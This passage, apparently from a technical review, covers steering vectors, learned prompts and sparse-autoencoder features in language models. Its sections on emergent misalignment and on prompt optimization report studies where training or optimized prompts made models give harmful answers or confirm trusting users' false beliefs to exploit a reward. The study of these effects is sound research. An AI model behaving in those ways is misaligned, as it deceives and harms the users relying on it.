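so v and v + v₀ produce the same output. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. You can add any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour, and no amount of testing outputs will single out one of them. In the politeness example, g plays the role of J and the null space is the line along (0.8, −0.6), which is why the two starting points ended at equally good vectors.

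The algebra is right, but it may not apply exactly to a real model. J depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the output for one prompt may have an effect for another. J also has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every coordinate of the activation, and because there are far more tokens than coordinates, it need not have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite earlier evidence that networks respond only weakly to most directions, which would make vectors that differ along those directions nearly, but not exactly, equivalent.

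Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts. The activations varied noticeably along only 57 to 139 directions, depending on the model and layer, and they treated the rest as inert. But 200 prompts can't span more than 200 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have seemed inert regardless of the null space's true size. Also, a direction along which activations rarely vary may still affect later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the low-variance directions are the ones with no effect.

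Their behavioural tests are more informative. They computed mean-difference vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They added random vectors at right angles to each one and had classifiers score the replies. On average, the scores moved by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their threshold of 0.2 for a non-negligible effect. When they tested several kinds of prompt, the shifts for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

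The same additions clearly changed the rest of the output. The extra vector moved the logits by 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector itself had in Qwen, and by 54% to 84% as much in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath are reassured that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did. This would be expected even without a null space, since the replacement removes the effect of v and also adds the effect of the random vector. For formality in Llama, v moved the logits by 119 and the perpendicular vector moved them by 64. If those two changes are at right angles, the replacement should move the logits by √(119² + 64²), or 135, which is close to the measured value of 137.

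The experiments support a narrower claim than the proof. Many vectors can have about the same effect on a trait score while differing in their other effects on the output. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor test of whether two vectors steer the same trait. But the vectors may not be interchangeable, because they could have different side effects that the trait score doesn't measure.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared mean differences with the directions of greatest variation in the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The lowest cosine is hard to explain with a null space. Part of the second vector points against the first, so for both to steer sentiment equally, the part at right angles to the first would have to make up for that opposing effect. It seems more likely that neither vector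 changed sentiment much at the strength tested.

In 2024 Jacob Goldman-Wetzler reported more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made a small Qwen model write code. A linear response can't easily explain so many. If adding a vector v has effect g·v for some fixed vector g, the squared effects of orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most the squared length of g. So if 800 of them are equally effective, each has at most 1/√800, or about 3.5%, of the effect of the best possible unit vector. Either there was a vector at least 28 times as effective at the same length, or the model's response was far from linear, for example because any large enough vector in a broad range of directions makes the model write code.

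### Different vectors, shared circuits

Vectors that look unrelated might still act through the same parts of the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this for refusal, a behaviour for which other researchers have described more than one direction. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared a mean-difference vector, one trained on next-token loss and one trained on preferences. The pairwise cosine similarities were between 0.10 and 0.42.

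For each vector, Cheng and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that can carry the steering effect without the others. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the next token, then added the most important ones until the circuit recovered 85% of the effect. This took roughly a tenth of the connections. For any two vectors, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit was also in the larger one.

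Overlap alone can mislead, since a few missing connections might be essential. Cheng and colleagues therefore steered with one vector but let its effect pass only through a circuit they had found for another vector. Most of the effect remained in every combination, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of it.

A low cosine is compatible with this, because two vectors can share much more than their cosine seems to suggest. Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of a common part of length c plus a remainder unrelated to the other vector's. Their cosine is then c², so cosines of 0.10 and 0.42 allow common parts of length 0.32 and 0.65. The coordinates that mattered most for steering also overlapped well above chance, which is consistent with the vectors sharing more than their cosine suggests.

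The comparison covers one behaviour in two small models, and the researchers added all three vectors at the same layer. The circuit may also be the model's usual route to refusing, in which case any vector that changed refusals would have to act through it, whatever else the vector contained. Even so, this is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar scores would be.

### Strength and side effects

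How hard to push can matter more than whether to average or train. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* gives AxBench scores, from 0 to 2, for several ways of setting the strength:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Next-token loss, strength fixed at 1 in training | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Next-token loss, strength varied in training | 0.663 | 0.788 |
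| Next-token loss, strength trained with direction | 0.736 | 0.821 |
| Preference loss (RePS) | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 |

The trained vector that steered poorly in the earlier AxBench comparison was trained with its strength fixed at 1. When the researchers varied the strength during training and picked the best value afterwards, a vector trained with the same loss scored more than twice as high as the mean-difference vector. The earlier result was therefore mostly due to the procedure and is little evidence against training a vector for its effect.

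The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that a steering vector's strength should be scaled to the number of coordinates in the model's activations. If the activations have n coordinates of size around 1, a random direction of length 1 has coordinates of size around 1/√n. It needs a multiplier of about √n, or 60 for n = 3,600, to match the size of the activations. The researchers therefore start the strength at a multiple of √n and give it a much higher learning rate than the direction. A mean difference avoids part of this problem because its length is the distance between the two averages, although people usually tune its strength as well.

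Strong steering can do a lot of damage that AxBench doesn't measure. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B school arithmetic problems while steering it towards unrelated concepts. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 9% with a vector trained on next-token loss and to 4% with one trained on preferences. Accuracy was 89% when they asked for the concept in a prompt instead, and 68% when they used a vector trained to steer only four tokens of the prompt. The preference-trained vector had the best steering score of the full-text vectors in the table, but slightly worse arithmetic than the next-token one. The arithmetic test didn't include the mean difference, so it can't show whether training causes more damage than averaging for the same steering effect.

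### Target wording and disagreeing examples

A trained steering vector can achieve a low loss by changing the model's wording without changing the underlying behaviour. Dunefsky and Cohan studied what happens when someone starts Gemma 2 2B's answer with a falsehood, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician. The model usually continues with "Just kidding!" and corrects itself. Their trained vectors removed phrases like this from every continuation, but the model still switched to the truth without announcing the correction. A mean-difference vector had the same flaw, so the problem wasn't specific to optimization.

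In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the vector trained on a target that didn't mention any particular hint worked about as well as the one trained on tailored targets. The cosine similarity between the two was between 0.23 and 0.43 in the three models. The Einstein vectors would have looked like a complete success in a search for the target words, so checking for this problem requires looking at what the model does when it can't use those words.

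Averages have a weakness of their own, which is that the individual differences may not agree. Scale each example's difference to length 1, and let ρ be the average cosine between pairs of them. With many examples, the length of their mean is about

$$\|\bar d\| \approx \sqrt{\rho}$$

and the average cosine between one example's difference and the mean is also √ρ. If ρ is 0.81, the mean is close to every example. If it is 0.04, the typical example has a cosine of 0.2 with the vector that is supposed to represent it.

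*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested whether this matters, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, behaviours whose differences agreed more in direction could be steered more reliably. For each behaviour, the study also built vectors from seven types of prompt, which pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall. Behaviours that responded well to one type tended to respond well to the others. The behaviour seems to have affected steering more than the exact prompts did, much as the test questions mattered more than the source of the vector in the study of hints.

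Disagreement has more than one cause, and some causes are easier to fix than others. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* used five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions for each concept, so variation between instruction pairs can be separated from variation between questions. If the pairs give different directions on the same question, some may be badly written, and removing them can help. If they give similar directions on each question but the direction changes from one question to the next, the model represents the concept differently across questions. The paper calls this variation granularity, and averaging over it produces a direction that may suit none of the questions well.

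Higher granularity was associated with worse steering even after a search over layers and strengths. Its correlation with the best score found was −0.46, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation between concepts. The paper argues that a useful single direction often exists anyway and is only hard to find, and its results partly support this. Getting close to the best result took 40% fewer trials on average when the search covered only the layers where the differences agreed most. Training may help because a trained vector doesn't have to equal the average of the differences, but it is still one direction for every question.

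### Narrow and general misalignment

Sometimes the training examples all agree but still don't determine the target. Researchers found that training a model on harmful examples from one area, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which they call emergent misalignment. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that a vector trained on a single example of harmful code also made a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions.

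Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why training doesn't produce only the narrow behaviour. They trained a 48-layer model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice from other areas to the training data didn't separate the two behaviours. General misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and when the share was smaller, the model learned neither behaviour well.

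Training repeatedly on a handful of examples could keep the bad behaviour within medicine, but the model then gave bad medical advice much less often. Training on the medical examples with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other areas worked better. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's on questions from those areas. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This worked for a single steering vector as well as for larger changes to the weights, so even one vector can confine the bad behaviour to medicine.

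Without the penalty, training prefers the general solution. Turner, Soligo and colleagues explain this by efficiency and stability. They define efficiency as reaching a low loss with small parameters. After rescaling each solution to various sizes, they found that the general one had a lower loss on the medical examples even when the narrow one was at its best size. To measure stability, they mixed noise y, at right angles to the solution x, into it:

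$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

At every noise level ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's. When training continued from narrow solutions without the penalty, the models drifted back to general misalignment.

It is odd that the general solution, which is bad at everything, does better than the narrow one even at giving bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that the narrow solution needs something like a test for whether a question is medical, and that rare failures of that test raise the loss sharply. Suppose the general solution gives every target a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. If the narrow solution gives 0.6 in 95% of cases but 0.001 in the other 5%, its average loss is 0.83. A reader objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so the test shouldn't fail often.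 The explanation remains a guess, but the measurements of loss and stability don't depend on it.

The examples of bad medical advice fit at least two targets, and the loss on those examples doesn't penalize anything the model does elsewhere. Training therefore produced the target that was easier to represent. The added penalty specifies what should stay the same. Testing a solution at only one strength can also miss the difference between the targets. With a weaker penalty, some solutions gave no misaligned answers to general questions at first but did so once the researchers scaled them up.

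Averaging can also produce a steering vector that induces misalignment. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* starts from a model that became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The mean difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers gave a direction that strongly induced misalignment in the original chat model. Directions from models trained on different harmful datasets were similar, which suggests there might be one general direction for misalignment.

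Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that. They found high cosines only between directions from models trained on data in similar formats. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77 across layers, compared with −0.04 for those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Rewriting the training data in a different format, without changing its content, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model's activations made the model more misaligned, while removing its own direction made it less misaligned.

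"General" misalignment seems to extend well beyond medicine but weaken as questions become less like the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions whose activations in the original model were further from the training examples got less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Averaging the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and picking the best layer probably make the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. But the untrained models showed almost no such correlation, so the pattern does seem to come from the training. A vector that passes a test on a few familiar kinds of question may therefore do something else on the rest.

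## Written prompts and learned prompts

A soft prompt enters the model at the same place as a written instruction, but reading it as text usually produces gibberish. The gibberish may mean that the written instruction left something out or that the optimizer found a shortcut, but it may also mean very little.

### How prompt tuning works

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, described the simplest way to learn a prompt. Prompt tuning places k extra vectors, P, in front of the vectors for the input x and lets the model run as usual. The loss for an example with correct answer y is

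$$L(P) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid P, x)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. Gradient descent adjusts P and leaves θ alone. In the largest model that Lester and his co-authors used, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers, compared with 11 billion weights. At that size, learned prompts did about as well on a set of eight language tasks as retraining the whole model.

Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens nearest to each learned vector. The neighbours of a single vector often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole made little sense. Prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, had many neighbours like "science" and "engineering", and about a fifth of those questions concern nature or science. The nearest words can therefore hint at the topic of the data without describing the task.

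As in token searches without a fluency term, nothing in this loss favours readable text. Readable prompts are also a tiny part of the space. For prompts of k tokens, the lowest possible training losses satisfy

$$\min_{\text{any vectors}} L \;\le\; \min_{\text{any tokens}} L \;\le\; \min_{\text{readable text}} L$$

because each set contains the next one. We should therefore expect the winner to be unreadable even when some readable prompt is almost as good.

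### Prompts that read as a different task

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, proposed that the nearest tokens can say anything at all. According to their hypothesis, for every prompt length, model and dataset D there is a small Δ such that, for any text t of that length, some learned prompt P̃ satisfies

$$\left|\ell(\tilde P; D) - \ell(P^*; D)\right| < \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{proj}(\tilde P) = t$$

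Here ℓ is the average loss on test data, P* is the best learned prompt of the same length, and proj replaces each vector with its nearest token. The hypothesis doesn't specify how small Δ has to be, so the experiments mainly estimate Δ.

To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues started from the vectors of the text, E(t), and minimized

$$\ell(P; D) + \gamma\,\frac{\|P - E(t)\|^2}{k}$$

The second term penalizes P for moving away from the text, and γ sets the size of the penalty. The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and 62 texts unrelated to the tasks. About half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences. The last column of the table measures how many words the projected prompt shared with the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

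| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Match to the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Movie reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

One learned prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, even though its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated movie reviews, though its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

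Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons why such prompts exist. Many vectors share the same nearest token, so each text corresponds to a region of prompts. And because a prompt passes through every layer of the model, small changes to it can have large effects on the output.

In the politeness example, suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "rude" at (0, 0) and "polite" at (2, 0), and an input vector (x, y) raises the politeness score by 0.6x + 0.8y. The word "polite" raises it by 1.2. So does the vector (0, 1.5), which is 1.5 away from "rude" and 2.5 away from "polite". Anyone who interpreted this vector by its nearest word would take it as an instruction to be rude. In GPT-2, a 14-token text leaves nearly 18,000 numbers to adjust within its region, so there is far more room for a prompt's effect to differ from what its nearest words suggest. The average accuracy loss was also smaller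 in larger models, at 0.2% in the largest GPT-2 and 1.2% in the smallest.

The experiment proves that misleading prompts exist, but it doesn't show how often ordinary prompt tuning produces them. Khashabi and colleagues built theirs to be misleading, by starting at the unrelated text and penalizing any departure from it. They also found that holding a prompt close to a true description of its task reduced accuracy about as much (1.6% on average) as holding it close to irrelevant text (1.5%), and took this as further evidence that learned prompts don't relate to the task. I would expect the same result from any model that barely understands instructions, and GPT-2 had no training in following them. Either way, the practical risk remains that a company could sell a prompt for ranking job applicants whose nearest words look harmless while the prompt itself discriminates.

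### Rewarding readable text

An obvious remedy is to reward readability as well as accuracy. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, separate two requirements. A prompt is faithful if its text version does what the vectors do, and scrutable if a person can understand the text. They measured scrutability by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable:

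$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

To guarantee faithfulness, they then trained prompts made of real tokens for a small GPT-2 model that classified movie reviews. The training rewarded accuracy and, in some runs, low perplexity.

| Reward | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 15 tokens | Start of the 15-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.81 | 0.78 | Platform Offline Remote Student |
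| Accuracy and a little perplexity | 0.71 | 0.69 | Site Site Site Manager Manager |
| Perplexity only | 0.50 | 0.50 | Options Info Info Info |

Accuracy fell by about ten points, and the prompts still didn't explain anything. The optimizer lowered perplexity by repeating common words, because a word becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. For example, if a 15-word prompt repeats one word, with a probability of 0.001 the first time and 0.5 each time after that, its perplexity is about 3. A sensible instruction whose words each have a probability of 0.05 has a perplexity of 20, so by this measure it is much less readable than the repetition.

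Patel and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental. They are right in the sense that restricting the search can never lower the best possible training loss, but their experiments give little evidence of how large the trade-off is. A model as small as theirs may not have been able to use a clear instruction even if the search had found one. Their soft prompts for BoolQ give even less evidence, because the best reached only 62% accuracy, roughly what a model gets by always answering yes.

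### Putting vectors into words

*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* trained a model to translate soft prompts into text instead of looking up the nearest tokens. Using Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained a 20-vector soft prompt for each of 539 language tasks, then trained a copy of the model to produce each task's written instructions from its vectors. They tested the translator on 96 new tasks by using its translations as prompts.

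The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches the reference answer in the same order. The translations scored 0.22, retaining about 32% of the performance, compared with 13% for an earlier method that needs no training. The translations' score reflects some selection, since the researchers sampled ten for each task and kept the one that worked best on training examples.

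The 32% figure understates how well the translator works. On the training tasks, the original human instructions scored only 0.24. If the held-out tasks were similar, the translator recovered most of what an ordinary instruction achieves, and most of the loss comes from the gap between instructions and soft prompts. Some of that gap may be a trivial matter of answer format. If the reference answer is "B" and the model writes "The correct answer is B", ROUGE-L gives it 0.33 even though the answer is correct. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples gets the model to write only the letter. An instruction could do the same, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with instructions that specify the format exactly.

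The translator was also trained only on descriptions of each task, so it could not learn how the soft prompt solved the task. It could describe a task as sorting reviews into positive and negative, but not identify which features of a review mattered. Some translations were wrong. For a prompt that rated movie reviews from terrible to great, the translator produced instructions for spotting invitations and requests to retweet.

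A translation may work well as a prompt for reasons that have little to do with the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested this in a model that finds objects in images. The researchers had the model describe objects while a soft prompt was active, then summarized the descriptions into a written prompt, which scored 12.5 on a standard detection measure. A prompt produced the same way without the soft prompt scored 12.2. Most of the success therefore came from asking the model for descriptions, though the soft prompt helped more on aerial photographs, where the model was weak. *Learning to Translate* needs a similar control, such as giving the translator the vectors for a different task.

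Even an accurate translation may not help a person understand the prompt. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained the vector of a single new word so that a request for "a [new word] answer" would produce a one-sentence reply. When they asked the model, Gemma, for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They call this a machine-only synonym, a word that affects the model in the intended way but makes little sense to people.

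### Does searching over fluent text close the gap?

Sometimes the best prompt is readable and the search just fails to find it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, told a Qwen model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then tried to recover the instruction from 10,000 of its replies. If s* is the true instruction, the expected loss of any other prompt s is

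$$L(s) = H + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x, s)\big)$$

H is the unavoidable randomness of the replies and doesn't depend on s. The second term can't be negative and is zero when s equals s*, so no prompt of any kind can do better than the true instruction. Hu and colleagues argue that, under mild conditions, no other text does equally well.

| Prompt | Loss on held-out replies | Runs that named the animal |
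|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 0.410 | |
| No prompt | 0.523 | |
| Token search | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| Token search with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 of 20 |
| Soft prompt put into words | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |

Token search swaps one token at a time, using gradients to choose promising replacements. It produced gibberish with a clearly higher loss than the readable instruction. Penalizing gibberish raised the loss further because the search then had even more trouble moving between good prompts. The method in the last row trained a soft prompt, then asked the same model to repeat its instructions. It built the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss. Searching among vectors first and then converting the result to fluent text worked better than searching among tokens from the start.

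This worked less reliably when the model's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. In about a third of the runs, the search tried a prompt that named the animal but chose a different prompt. Hu and colleagues think that a more generic prompt sometimes fitted the replies better, and that words can only approximate some changes to a model.

Another approach is to have a language model propose revisions based on a prompt's failures. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also gives the model any written feedback, such as an error message, and keeps a pool of the revisions that improved results. It chooses the next prompt to revise from those that are best on at least one validation example, which stops the search from focusing only on a single early success.

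One of Agrawal and colleagues' starting prompts told the model only to produce a search query from a question and a summary of a document it had already found. The final prompt explained that the query should look for what the first document lacked. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish and the question concerned the wider region, the model should search for the region. With revised prompts throughout the system, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on these questions rose from 38 to 69. Prompts they had developed on Qwen3 8B, a much weaker model, raised it to 66 when used unchanged. Most of the gain must therefore have come from information that both models could use, which is good evidence that the original instructions were incomplete.

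Across six benchmarks, the same method raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while reinforcement learning reached 48.9 with about six times as many attempts. The prompt writer could read what had gone wrong, whereas reinforcement learning received only a score for each attempt, so this result doesn't show that words can express more than weights can. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't compare the method with soft prompts.

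Reinforcement learning did better in some other settings. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) applied GEPA to three tasks with exploitable rewards. In two of them, no written prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the prompt writer examples from the model trained by reinforcement learning only narrowed the gap.

So restricting the search to fluent text can close the gap when the missing information is a rule that someone could have written down, but it doesn't seem to in general. For example, Zhang and colleagues' written advice to check one's work had almost none of their soft prompt's effect, though nobody had searched for the best wording.

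Fluent text can also have effects that its meaning doesn't explain. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompt they found called for the same answers in the same format but included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, which a person reading the prompt would not have predicted.

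### Turning a vector into text and back

A steering vector and a piece of text can sometimes produce the same behaviour. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* tested this by making models answer English questions in German. The researcher averaged the difference in activations between German and English examples, added the resulting vector at four layers, and recorded the activations just before the reply. A token search then looked for 20 tokens to put after the question that would produce the same activations without the vector. The loss was

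$$\sum_{\ell,\,p}\|a_{\ell,p} - t_{\ell,p}\|^2$$

where a is the activation with the added text, t is the activation with the vector, and the sum runs over the four layers and the token positions between the question and the reply.

In Gemma 2 2B, the vector produced German answers to 90% of 30 questions, and the added text did so for 87%. In three other small models, the text produced German answers 97% to 100% of the time. The experiment then did the reverse, turning the text into a vector by subtracting the activations without the text from the activations with it. Adding this vector at twice its original size produced German answers to 63% of the questions when each question used its own vector, and to 80% when they all used the average. Averaging probably cancelled some of the changes that were specific to one question.

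These results support a rough equivalence. At its original size, a question's own vector worked only 50% of the time, compared with 87% for the text it came from. This is probably because the model can attend to the added text throughout its reply, while the vector acts only at a few positions before the reply. The recovery is also a little circular, because the search had chosen the text to imitate a steering vector. A stronger test would extract the vector from an ordinary request to answer in German. Many different vectors can have similar effects, so success in both directions wouldn't make either vector the unique meaning of the text.

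The study also compared a search over tokens with a search over arbitrary vectors, using the same loss. With a weaker steering vector as the target, Gemma answered in German 53% of the time with tokens and 97% with vectors. Replacing those learned vectors with their nearest tokens reduced the rate to zero. But searching the larger space of vectors didn't always help. With the stronger target, a small Qwen model answered in German 97% of the time with tokens and only 70% with vectors, because the vectors often led it to write nothing.

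Making the text readable partway through the search improved the results. A single unreadable string trained on 20 questions worked on 73% of new questions in Gemma 2 2B, but on 5% of the training questions in the larger Gemma 2 9B. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the string as fluent text halfway through the search and the search then continued, the result worked on 97% and 100% of new questions, respectively. The final loss was about the same, so a closer match to the activations doesn't explain the improvement. The rewrite may have introduced something closer to an ordinary request for German, which any of these models could follow.

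### What an unreadable prompt reveals

A prompt's unreadability alone shows little more than the size of the search space. The best evidence comes from *Prompts have evil twins*, in which Melamed and McCabe (2023) started with readable prompts and searched for other strings that would make the model respond in the same way. They found unintelligible strings, many of which also worked on other models. Since the search aimed to copy the effect of a readable prompt, the strings' unreadability can't be evidence that the original instruction was incomplete.

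This suggests a test for any unreadable prompt that performs about as well as a written one. The test repeats the search from several random starting points, then runs it again with the written prompt's outputs as the target. If the strings differ each time but the behaviour stays the same, the wording carries no special information, though the behaviour may still differ in ways the comparison missed. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier findings that machine-made prompts often take different paths through a model's layers, and that shuffling their tokens can do more or less damage than shuffling a natural prompt, depending on the model.

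A performance gap is more informative. Researchers can test whether the written instruction was incomplete by adding the suspected missing rule and measuring how much of the gap closes on new examples. Trying the revised instruction on another model helps to separate missing information from one model's quirks, as it did for the search queries. If the rule came from translating a soft prompt, the same procedure should also be run without the soft prompt as a control. If adding the rule doesn't close the gap, the result is harder to interpret, because there may be a better wording that nobody has tried.

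Researchers can test learned prompts for shortcuts by changing the suspected cue too, because a prompt that relies on the cue will lose its advantage. If the prompt is readable, they can also delete the line that describes the shortcut. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, the reward favoured agreeing with false beliefs, but only when the user seemed trusting. The optimized prompt contained plain English instructions to sort users into sceptics and believers and to confirm the believers' suspicions. Across the three tasks, removing such instructions generally reduced the exploitation and improved true performance, although a few leftover phrases still encouraged the exploitation indirectly.

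Testing on a new domain is a useful check when nobody knows what the cue might be. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions from school textbooks. The soft prompt scored 66.8 and a fully retrained model scored 54.3, though the two had scored the same on Wikipedia. The soft prompt had fewer numbers to adjust, which may have left less room for shortcuts. They would have needed to compare it with a written prompt on the same model to find out whether it had learned any shortcuts.

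## Sparse dictionaries and the labels of their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions before anyone describes them. If a direction labeled "politeness" doesn't make a model polite, the label may be wrong, the dictionary may have no good direction for politeness, or politeness may not correspond to a single direction.

### What the training rewards

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from that list:

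$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets low values to zero, so most entries of z are zero and none is negative. Researchers call each entry a feature. A feature's encoder vector (a row of W_enc) determines how active it is, and the feature adds its decoder vector (a column of W_dec) to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity.

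*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives a common form of the loss:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \beta\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the values in z, weighted by β. Some SAEs penalize the number of active features instead. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features, of which about 41 were active at a time. The model's activations have 2,304 coordinates.

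Nothing in this loss refers to human concepts. Suppose polite replies add a vector a to the activation and long replies add a vector b, where a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. For a reply that is both polite and long, a "polite" feature and a "long" feature each need a value of 1, so the penalty is 2β. A single feature along a + b could rebuild the same activation with a value of √2, for a penalty of 1.41β. If such replies are common, giving them their own feature lowers the loss, even though the two separate features already rebuilt the activation perfectly. The "polite" feature may then stay inactive on long polite replies. Researchers call this absorption, and Guo and colleagues note that it can spread one concept over several features.

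The loss doesn't include the model's output either. Two features can be equally useful for reconstructing activations but have very different effects on the next token, because those effects depend on later layers.

### Detecting and rebuilding

A feature's encoder and decoder vectors usually differ, and they should. Suppose feature A has the decoder vector (1, 0) and feature B has (0.6, 0.8). If A's encoder vector were also (1, 0), it would give 0.6 whenever B alone was present. The encoder vector (1, −0.75) avoids this error because it gives 1 for A's decoder vector and 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for B's.

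Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, connect this to the distinction between filters and patterns. Because the encoder detects the feature while the decoder generates it, they treat the decoder vector as the feature's representation and don't expect the encoder vector to be a clean representation. The two vectors may be closer in practice, since a threshold that discards weak readings can also suppress false alarms, but an angle between them is not evidence of an error.

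### How features get their labels

To label a feature, researchers usually run the model on a lot of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a person or another model what they have in common. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes the standard check as steering with that one feature at a typical strength. The label describes only the inputs that activate the feature most, so it can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what happens when someone adds the feature's decoder vector.

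Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They compared each feature's decoder vector with the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature strongly while the model read the prompt "In my experience,". They then took whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranked highest and computed

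$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

A feature for the word "primary" in an early layer had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school" repeatedly. The label correctly described the input, but later layers apparently used the feature as a sign that the current word was "primary" and predicted the word that usually comes next. A feature for "hair" in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

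Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Some that did had the same problem as "primary". For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

A feature with a low output score may still have a useful effect. The score covers only the next token after a three-word prompt, and its list of 20 tokens comes from a shortcut that skips the later layers. A feature in the middle of the model that acts mainly through those layers could get a low score and still change a long reply. Features in the middle layers did score low on both measures.

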